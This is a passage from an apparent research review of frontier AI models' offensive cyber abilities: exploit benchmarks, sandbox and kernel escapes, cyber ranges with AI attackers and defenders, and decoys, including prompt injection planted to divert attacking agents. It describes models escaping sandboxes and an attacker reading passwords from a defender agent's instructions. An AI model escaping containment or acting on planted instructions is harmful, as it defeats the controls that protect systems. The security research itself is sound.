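The kernel tasks also test sandboxes that share a kernel with the host. In each task, the model's program starts inside a restricted process in a virtual machine and has to take over the virtual machine's kernel to reach the secret. This sandbox stayed on in both rounds. GPT-5.5 escaped using 22 of the 193 kernel flaws when KASLR was off and user namespaces were available, and 8 of those exploits still worked with the defences on. One suitable kernel flaw can therefore be enough to escape such a sandbox, but the models didn't manage it with most of the flaws within two hours. Wang and colleagues point out that kernel flaws often depend on timing the attacker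 can't fully control, and that an exploit may need rebuilding for each version of the kernel.

Some of the surviving exploits got around the defences because they needed only part of an address and could guess the few missing bits. Others, in V8, escaped the heap sandbox through parts of the engine that researchers already knew allowed it. Some kernel exploits used side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing, to find where the kernel was in memory. In all these cases the models applied published ideas to flaws they had just been given, without needing new kinds of attack.

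#### What an exploit costs

GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, or roughly $31,000 for the whole benchmark. Its 120 successes cost about $260 each, including the cost of the failures. If the same spending had produced only the 21 exploits that survived the defences, each would have cost about $1,500. This figure is rough because runs with the defences on may cost more or less than runs without them. By this estimate, the defences made a working exploit nearly six times as expensive, but still cheap for anyone with a valuable target.

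By the same calculation, the defences raised GPT-5.4's cost per exploit eighteenfold, from about $420 to $7,600. Most of that difference comes from the defences stopping nearly all of GPT-5.4's exploits, since its runs were cheaper than GPT-5.5's.

#### How far the numbers can be trusted

The drop somewhat overstates the effect of the defences. Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that a model had already solved. A model that solves a task once may fail the next time by chance, so some of those reruns would have failed even with the defences off. Tasks that a model missed in the first round couldn't offset these failures, because they weren't rerun. Rerunning the solved tasks without defences would show how much of the drop is due to chance. Wang and colleagues also switched on all the defences for a target together, so the comparison can't show whether, say, ASLR or the heap sandbox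 did more to protect V8.

Other parts of the design make the models look weaker than they are. Each model got one attempt per task, whereas an attacker with a private copy of the software can try repeatedly. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. When Mythos Preview had six hours per task, its successes kept increasing with no clear plateau, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, stopped improving after the first half hour. The models also had no specialised tools for finding or exploiting flaws.

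The rule about using the given flaw also hides many successes that would matter to a real attacker, who can use any flaw that works. With defences off, Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks but used the given flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 and used the given flaw in 120. In the remaining cases, the models used a different vulnerability, often a more useful one that they noticed while studying the first.

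But the models had help that many attackers lack. They started with a known flaw and an input that triggered it, could reset the target whenever they crashed it, and had nobody watching for failed attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block such requests. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

Perhaps the largest omission is the rest of the browser. The V8 tasks run the engine in a small stand-alone program, without the process sandbox that surrounds a web page in Chrome. A model that gets past the heap sandbox in these tasks would still have to escape the process sandbox in a real browser. In one task, GPT-5.4 turned a flaw that crashed only the developers' test version of V8 into a working exploit for the release version. It no longer succeeded once ASLR and the sandboxes were back on.

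ExploitGym also has no Windows, iPhone or Android targets, and it cannot switch on memory tagging, a newer protection in which the processor labels blocks of memory and stops a program that uses an address with the wrong label. ASLR hides where code and data sit in memory, whereas tagging can catch the faulty access, so results for one are a poor guide to the other.

### A harder test of V8

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far each model got in exploiting 41 known V8 flaws with the defences on, whereas ExploitGym begins with them off. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the deployed version. The models received the patch and a description of the flaw, and had 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call.

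Automatic checks recorded which of 16 possible achievements, grouped into five tiers, each model reached. A model must first reach the flawed code, then trigger the flaw, gain control over memory inside the heap sandbox, gain control over memory outside it, and finally run its own code. When a model fails, researchers can therefore see which layer stopped it.

All eight public models tested could routinely reach the flawed code and cause crashes, but the heap sandbox stopped all except GPT-5.5, which got past it on a single flaw. GPT-5.5 ran its own code only when Lee and Brumley replaced their standard setup with OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, ran its own code in the standard setup on 18 of the 41 flaws.

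In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview's total rises by three successes to 21 when the results of a second setup are included. The second setup prompts a model to continue if it stops early and warns it when it is running out of turns. The increase is another sign that a single fixed test underestimates a persistent attacker.

The weaker models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. They made some progress inside the sandbox with flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled programs. They made no progress with flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, because those require reasoning about several stages of optimisation and exactly when each one happens. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types, so a defender who had ranked the compiler flaws as less urgent because they were harder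 to exploit would have underestimated the risk from this model, though not from the others.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench, a far higher rate than in ExploitGym, where it started with 185 V8 flaws and produced 17 exploits that survived the defences. The choice of flaws probably explains much of the gap. ExploitBench takes its flaws from a list that tracks exploits for V8, while many of ExploitGym's come from automated testing and may be impossible to exploit. ExploitBench also supplies the patch and allows several attempts. Neither rate is the chance that a random V8 flaw leads to an exploit, but the ExploitBench rate is the better guide for a flaw known to be exploitable.

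One success bears on whether complexity protects software. The known exploits for a flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, which is a drawback for an attacker who may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off. Lee and the person who wrote one of them had discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried it out without any public description of the technique to work from. This is a single case, but it is the kind of failure to expect from a friction control, because the obstacle was tedious work that the model could do.

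As in ExploitGym, the test ends inside V8. Cheng and colleagues compare full success to taking control of one browser tab, which an attacker would still have to escape.

### Complete targets

Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos Preview on complete systems with all the usual defences on. The tests show which combinations of defences held, but they can't show what any one layer contributed because there were no matched runs with the defences off.

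Mythos Preview could chain flaws to exploit the Linux kernel from an ordinary account, but not from another machine. This is probably because an attacker who can already run programs on the machine can make system calls freely. That gives them many more chances to leak addresses and arrange memory before they attack.

An intruder inside a container has the same advantage, because they can already run code and make system calls to the host's kernel. The kernel's good record against remote attack is therefore little evidence that a container will hold an intruder. Containing them requires limiting what they can request from the kernel.

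A second experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows how such a limit can work. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and, for more than half of those, wrote exploits that gained administrator rights. Both exploits that the researchers published needed permission to administer the network, which most hardened machines don't give to ordinary programs. A sandbox that withheld this permission would have stopped both, even if nobody knew about the flaws. But the researchers add that they are reporting other exploits of similar complexity that need no special permission.

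Mythos Preview also got through the additional layers in browsers. In one case, it chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the sandbox around the web page and the operating system's sandbox. In another, researchers worked with the model to combine a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a kernel flaw, producing a web page that let an attacker write to the kernel of any visitor's machine. The second chain is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone because people helped, but it still counts against relying on several sandboxes to stop a single attacker.

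The virtual machine performed best, though the evidence is very limited. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that an attacker could easily use to disrupt the host, but the model couldn't use it to take control of the host. This fits the idea that a sandbox is stronger when it shares less with the host. One failed exploit can't establish that, particularly since this monitor was written in a memory-safe language and many others are not.

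Carlini and colleagues call KASLR a hard barrier even though they report chains that bypass it. In one case, the model didn't need a memory-reading flaw to bypass it, because the kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs one of its addresses.

### What newer models can do

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, judged that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and that older benchmarks partly hid the jump because the leading models had almost reached the maximum score. Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model, and by September 2026 several other models were at or above its level.

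| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

These scores come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists the two Mythos scores under the name Fable. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. This is also true of the November release, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

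Mythos Preview's 157 successes correspond to 17.5%, but the rise since then is not all due to better models. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and removed the time limit for its own two models, whereas Mythos Preview had two hours. More importantly, OpenAI gives no comparison with the defences off and on, so the scores can't show whether the defences also stop fewer of the newer models' exploits, though the pattern in the May results suggests that they do.

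ExploitBench scores have also risen, but they are easy to misread because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a comparison by the security vendor Penligent based on OpenAI's figures, lists Mythos 5 at 78%, Mythos Preview at 74.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5%. OpenAI later reported 78.5% for Sol after changing the scoring and the test equipment, so a gap of a few points means little. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms its Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

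GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of the old vulnerabilities in the test may have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and instead used a different one that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The goal was to run code in V8 and in official releases of Chrome for Linux. Astra scored 39%. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits. The drop from 100% to 39% does not isolate the effect of memorisation, because the newer test also has harder targets and gives no credit for partial progress, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. The 39% score is still more useful to a defender because it comes from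 unfamiliar flaws. Astra also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities, so patching the known flaw might not have been enough.

#### Hardened browsers and kernels

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system kernel and told it to find flaws in them on its own. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself in parallel.

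After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted its exploit to that release in another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra took at most 12 hours to go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened configuration.

The extra 12 hours in the browser test are about the closest available measure of how much time the missing protections add to an attack on a complete product. The figure comes from a single run, and Astra already had most of a working attack when timing began. Even so, it suggests that the protections delayed the model by less than a day, while a defender typically needs weeks to install a patch.

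Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. This may conflict with OpenAI's result less than it seems to, because the two companies may mean different things by "hardened" and Irregular ran its tests without internet access. The safest reading is that in autumn 2026 a determined user of Astra could break some well-protected products, while others still withstood attack.

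The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits, so most attackers can't simply ask it to repeat these results. But the model's provider controls this safeguard, so an organisation can't count it among its own layers. It also doesn't stop an attacker who obtains an equally capable model without such a safeguard.

#### Software used as a sandbox

OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 targets inspired by software in its own systems, all but one of which had previously unknown vulnerabilities. The targets were runtimes, which execute other programs' code; parsers, which read files in a particular format; and proxies, which control outgoing connections. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies. Sol broke one runtime and nothing else.

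Five runtimes are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a strong reason not to use a runtime as the only barrier around untrusted code. OpenAI surrounds its runtimes with containers, operating system protections and hardened virtual machines, and uses the test as a guide to where strengthening the first layer would help most.

Some escapes involve no memory error. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Astra found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. Canaries and ASLR do nothing against a flaw like this, because the phone's software was running as programmed and the mistake was in the sandbox's rules.

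## Cyber-range trials: network segmentation and live defenders

The laboratory tests end once the attacker controls a program or a machine. Most intruders want something further inside, such as a customer database or the administrator accounts for the whole network. Whether they get it depends on which other machines they can reach and whether anyone is watching, and cyber ranges can test both.

### What it takes to cross a boundary

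Administrators usually enforce segmentation by giving each part of the network its own block of addresses and sending all traffic between the parts through a firewall, which checks every connection against a list of rules. One rule might let the web servers connect to the database server only on the database's port, a numbered entry point for network traffic. The last rule usually drops any traffic the earlier rules didn't allow. A firewall on each machine can apply the same kind of list to restrict connections within a segment.

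An intruder needs a route to cross a boundary between segments. The firewall rules may allow one on purpose, or a mistake may leave one open, such as a forgotten machine connected to both segments. The service at the other end normally requires a login, so the intruder usually also needs a credential or a flaw in that service. A credential for the firewall is especially valuable because its holder can rewrite the rules.

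### AISI's 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in nine groups. The steps include exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours.

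AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A route this long can lose much of its protective value after a modest improvement in the attacker. A model that gets past each step 96% of the time finishes all 32 about 27% of the time, and one that manages 98% finishes about 52% of the time. This calculation is rough because real steps are not equally hard, but it fits a later result. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts.

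The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole simulation, and that downloadable models are about seven months behind. A run of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that performs roughly as well as Opus 4.5. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the computing budget adds about the same amount of progress, with no plateau so far.

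The Last Ones had no defenders or security software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI tested the downloadable models under the same easy conditions. If every step had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acted on, as in the earlier example, Mythos Preview's 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. AISI had also planted a route through the network, so the results show that models can find and follow such a route, but not how often real networks have one.

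### A hardened network without a planted route

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation with its own administrators, who have no rights in other forests unless someone grants them.

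Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects and blocks malicious activity). The models started with network access but no accounts, and had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. This hash is a scrambled form of the password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often log in with it directly.

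| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The quickest success, by OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models found ways through that nobody had planted for them. To find these, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

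This is strong evidence that careful configuration alone no longer stops the best models, but weaker evidence about segmentation. A misconfigured router on the range let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the domain controllers, the servers that hold the accounts, without first taking over the outward-facing machines, so one boundary was in effect missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the services behind that boundary must still have been hard to break.

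The range also had nobody to respond to alerts. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the machine, because it worked badly inside the simulation. Turning it off may have made credentials easier to steal. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off too. Even so, a defender would have had to notice and act within 15 hours to interrupt the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. In Mandiant's real cases, the median intruder had 14 days.

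### Where to put an AI defender

An AI defender could respond within that time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents defend simulated networks against an attacking agent. Without defenders, the attacker took between 41% and 100% of the targets, depending on the range. The headline figure with defenders is 0% to 55%, but that excludes the least successful defenders.

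Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended runs. In one-hour runs on networks of 6 and 30 machines, the researchers compared three ways of placing defenders:

- One agent protects a single machine at an important point in the network.
- Every machine has its own agent, and the agents don't coordinate.
- One central agent has administrator access to every machine.

The attacker's score was the number of flags, or planted secrets, that it captured. With Opus 4.6 also defending, the results were as follows.

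| Defender | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 to $10 |
| Every machine | 0 | 0 | $11 and $63 |
| Central agent | 0 | 0 | $2.81 and $1.31 |

A defending agent on one machine did little because the attacker could break in through another. In the smaller network, two web servers had the same flaw in Struts, a framework for building web applications. The agent secured its own server within five minutes, so the attacker broke into the other one and found login keys that led to four databases, all with a default password. In the larger network, ten web servers shared a flaw, and the attacker captured two fewer flags when an agent protected one of them.

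Another placement, on the larger network's management database, could have tested a real boundary. That database led to nine others, so one agent there might have protected them all. But the attacker never found the open port leading to it, either in the undefended run or when an agent was on that machine. The databases stayed safe for the hour because the attacker missed the route, which is friction rather than a hard barrier.

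The agents achieved complete protection on the 30-machine network by setting every machine's firewall to drop incoming traffic by default. This made all the servers unreachable, and a web server is useless if nobody can reach it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted flags and did not check whether legitimate users could still work.

The result is more useful as evidence about emergencies, because it shows that a central agent can cut off a small network in minutes for a few dollars. This fits deSouza's advice to give staff advance approval to isolate systems. But an agent with administrator access to every system is also a new weakness that they all share. In an early run, the attacking and defending agents used the same management machine. The attacker found the administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and bypassed the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate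 machines.

### Two larger networks

Longer trials used two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that sells simulated networks for training. One imitates a technology company, with about 20 machines in seven segments. The other, a military exercise, imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines in six segments and a separate forest for each organisation. Each defender knew the layout, held the administrator passwords and had a 30-minute head start.

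Besides Opus 4.6, the researchers tried a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, which an organisation can run on its own equipment.

| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None (first session) | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
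| Military | None (all sessions) | About 48 h | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

(The 16 machines include some beyond the original 15.)

On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the domain's passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, found the defender's password-change commands in the logs, and used one of the new passwords to take over the domain. The attack took about three times as long as the faster undefended session and reached 45% fewer machines.

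The delay is the more convincing of those two effects. The attacker also ended the other undefended session with six machines, partly because some workstations crashed, so a total of six can occur without defenders.

The smaller model noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 took about two hours. The quick detection was of little use because the smaller model changed no passwords and didn't close the route the attacker was using. The attacker took as many machines as in the better undefended session. The model later locked itself out by disabling password logins before setting up a key, but this explains little of the loss because the attacker already controlled the domain.

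On the military network, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and contained the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker took no machines, compared with 16 when there was no defender, but this difference exaggerates the defender's effect because the attacker had needed about 48 hours to take those 16. In the first undefended session, which was closer in length to the defended one, the attacker took three machines, all firewalls.

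The smaller model's run on this network also raises doubts about how much the defender contributed. The model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it watched the wrong segment. The attacker still took nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Those protections might have stopped the attacker in the Opus 4.6 run as well.

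The researchers ran each defended setup on these two networks only once, and the attacker's results varied widely between undefended sessions. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so a careful intruder would probably take longer to detect. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies gain if customers decide they need AI defenders and ranges to test them in. The researchers did publish logs that include their own product's failures.

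### Does segmentation explain the difference?

With no defenders present, the attacker needed about 48 hours for the military network and about 4 for the company network. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that a network's layout is a significant barrier even to leading AI models. Dividing a network into segments probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since the company network had seven segments and the military one had six.

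The two times were also counted differently. The 48 hours is the total for several sessions, which the researchers also used to compare ways of organising the attacking agents. The 4 hours is only the faster of two sessions on the company network. Those two sessions together took a little over 9 hours, so the ratio between the totals is about five to one instead of more than eleven to one.

Part of the remaining difference is that the military network contains two organisations to compromise. It also had better passwords and limits on login attempts. The separate forests may have mattered more than the number of segments, because an administrator account stolen in one was no use in the other, so the network in effect segmented accounts as well as traffic. The attacker made its biggest breakthrough where that separation failed, by cracking an administrator password that gave it access to six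 machines it had not been able to enter before.

Balassone and colleagues did not time the undefended attacks again, but they ran 20 more defended attacks on the same two networks. Opus 4.6 attacked, imitating five known hacking groups, and either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini defended. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. If the networks were equally hard, this exact split would occur by chance about once in 185,000 times. The military network was clearly harder for this attacker, but the trials can't show which of its features made it harder.

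None of these trials ran the same network twice with only the segmentation changed. Such a test would compare an undivided network with a divided one that has the same machines, software and passwords, over at least ten runs each. It would then repeat the comparison with an attacker who has valid credentials, to see whether the boundaries still helped.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) includes something like the last part. The consultancy tested 18 models against an enterprise network, both with and without credentials. Only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. Four others gained full control of the domain, and another four moved between machines but got no further. But the main score combines the two conditions, so it doesn't show how much credentials helped.

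The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says that the network was defended and that the models had no supporting software, which probably limited their performance. Booz Allen sells security services and uses the results to call for faster government action, but it scored the attacks from network logs rather than from what the models reported.

### How attackers crossed the boundaries

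The attackers' methods are a better guide to what segmentation can do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the successful moves on the two CYBER RANGES networks to credentials. Some were unchanged default passwords, and others worked on several machines or had been left in files and command histories. The attacker also copied whole password databases from domain controllers. However, the researchers' tally includes one machine compromised through a software flaw in a medical-records program.

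The one-hour trials began instead with the flaw in Struts. The attacker on the larger network then tried to gain administrator rights through flaws in the operating system. Patches on the machines stopped it, but they only pushed it towards an easier method, and it guessed the default password.

This resembles the pattern in Verizon's breach data, where attackers use exploits mostly to get in and credentials for much of what they do afterward. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, similarly reports that most of the AI models that reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026 got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

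Credentials were especially damaging on the company network because some of them gave access to the firewalls that enforced the rules between segments. Those rules gave little protection once the attacker controlled the firewalls. The attacker found a password for the outer firewall in a configuration file, logged in to the inner firewall from there, and tunnelled its traffic through to the internal segments.

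Monitoring tools were even more valuable targets, because a tool that monitors every segment needs a route into every segment, and some can also run commands on the machines they monitor. In 8 of the 10 company-network attacks in the follow-up, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for investigating machines, and used it to control them. UNC5221 also went after backup and management systems in its real intrusions. Organisations should therefore put monitoring, backup and management systems behind their strictest boundaries, with credentials that work nowhere else.

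### Preparing before the attack

The most effective protections in these trials were in place before the attacker reached anything valuable. This supports the argument against fighting AI with AI in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) by Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. Attackers have used self-spreading programs for decades, and he thinks the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are neither new nor dependent on AI. On the military network, good passwords withstood attack while the smaller AI defender was focused elsewhere. Even the delay on the company network came mainly from changing passwords, which an administrator could have done months earlier.

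According to Martin, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The trials suggest that one reason is the damage a defending agent can do by mistake. An attacker loses little if its agent breaks a machine, but defending agents twice cut off access to machines they were supposed to protect or work from. In a company with customers, mistakes like that could do as much harm as a small intrusion. SecurityBrief also reports that leading models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders in a test by Simbian, a security vendor.

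AI may be more useful to defenders when they have time to check its work. AISI spent two weeks using several models to check a test copy of its research platform for misconfigurations. Its teams found and fixed several, including one in the cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

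## Deception experiments: canary tokens and decoys

The AI defenders in the range trials had to distinguish an intruder from other activity on the network, which took one of them about two hours. A canary token makes this easier because legitimate users have no need to touch it.

### From planted password to alarm

Suppose an administrator creates an account with no permissions and leaves its name and password in a file on a shared drive. An intruder searching the drive for passwords finds the file and tries to log in. The attempt fails and triggers an alarm, because the administrator has configured the login system to report any use of that account.

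The login record shows which machine the attempt came from. If the decoy password was stored on only one drive, the defenders also know that the intruder has read that drive. They can isolate the machine, change any real passwords on the drive and look for other signs of the same intruder.

A fake link alerts the defender when someone opens it, because the defender runs the server it points to. Fake passwords in a login database, known as honeywords, reveal that someone has stolen and cracked the database. An intruder who reads a fake credential without using it usually triggers no alarm.

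A decoy machine, a fake computer on the network that answers scans roughly as a real one would, works earlier in the intrusion. It can raise an alarm as soon as anyone contacts it. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) distinguishes such cheap decoys from honeypots, which are realistic enough for an intruder to break into and explore. Honeypots let defenders study an attacker's methods, but keeping one safe and convincing takes more work than many organisations can manage.

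Tokens and decoys should rarely cause false alarms. If staff or software set off each token by mistake once every five years, 50 tokens produce ten false alarms a year, compared with five a day from each detector in the earlier example. The defender has to allow for backup programs and virus scanners, which open every file.

AI assistants may become another source of false alarms. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate AI agent the correct key to a service, but the agent also fetched a page containing a planted key, chose that one instead and lost its access. This happened in one trial with a very small model, and in another trial a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. But organisations that let AI agents search their files should expect some of them to try keys they find there.

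### How many tokens are enough

If an intruder opens a share p of the files at random, the chance of opening at least one of n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of files opened | Tokens for a 50% chance | Tokens for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 20% | 4 | 11 |

These numbers apply to tokens that raise the alarm when the file is opened. If the tokens are passwords, an intruder who opens 5% of the files and tries half of the passwords they read has a 2.5% chance of using any given token. The defender then needs 91 tokens for a 90% chance of an alarm.

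Intruders don't open files at random, so a defender can give tokens names that intruders are likely to look for. If an intruder searches for file names containing "password" and opens half of the results, four tokens with such names give a 94% chance that the intruder opens at least one. An intruder who already knows which database to copy may open none of them, however many there are.

### Experiments with professional testers

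In Ferguson-Walter's first study, three experienced testers attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they didn't know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network but attracted 83% of the exploits. When the exploits failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools.

The researchers then warned the testers about decoys, but the testers still couldn't identify them. In the third round, the researchers removed all the decoys but gave the same warning, and the testers confidently labelled real machines as fake. Finally, the researchers gave the testers the decoy product's user guide, which showed them what set off an alarm. They avoided detection but had to use slower, older methods. The study had no comparison group, and the same three people learned from each round.

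The Tularosa Study was much larger. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 123 professional testers, who each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines. About half the testers' networks also had 50 decoys, which answered scans but resisted every exploit. Some testers in each half also read a warning that the network might contain deception.

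| Group | Testers | Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines, per tester | Minutes to first decoy alarm | Testers who tried to log in to a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | – | – |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | – | – |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 20.6 | 22 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 11.7 | 11 |

(EternalBlue is a well-known Windows exploit that worked on several of the real machines.)

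Testers who faced decoys typed fewer commands aimed at real machines, about 23 on average compared with 32. The outcome closest to a real breach was copying valuable files from the network. The researchers found evidence of this for 13 testers without decoys and 6 with them, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The detection result is stronger, because every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. That partly reflects conditions that favored detection, since a single packet could set off an alarm, most attackers start by scanning, and the testers faced no consequences for being noisy. The three testers with the user guide show that a patient and well-informed attacker can do better.

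The warning seems to have helped the defender. Warned testers set off their first alarm sooner, apparently because some went looking for the deception, and fewer of them tried to log in to a decoy. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect on progress, although some testers blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) also links belief in deception to confusion, self-doubt and frustration in the *Tularosa* data.

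Some of the delay came from having twice as many machines to examine. Ferguson-Walter reasonably argues that this is part of how decoys work in practice, but it makes the delay a friction control. An AI agent can examine 50 more machines with little effort and keep going after failed exploits. The alarms should hold up better against AI, because they depend on the attacker touching a decoy rather than giving up.

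Tularosa tested decoy machines, so it is only indirect evidence about canary tokens. *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues) tested deception on the machines participants were using and found that it could prevent them from completing a specific data theft. Those who completed the task took longer than participants without deception. Ferguson-Walter reports that participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

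### Planted text and newer models

AI agents act on the text that their tools return, so a defender can also try to mislead them through that text. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system of decoy services whose replies contain instructions meant to divert an attacking agent, a technique called prompt injection. At about the same time, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research put bait servers on the internet to find out whether AI agents were already attacking, as researcher reworr r describes. To tell agents from other visitors, the researchers planted instructions on the servers that an agent might follow and measured response times.

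*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) then tested a wider range of planted text, most of which did not use prompt injection. Some notes falsely said that all known flaws had been fixed. Elsewhere, promising file names formed trails that led nowhere. In all 20 trials, an agent followed a chain of 250 nested folders to the bottom.

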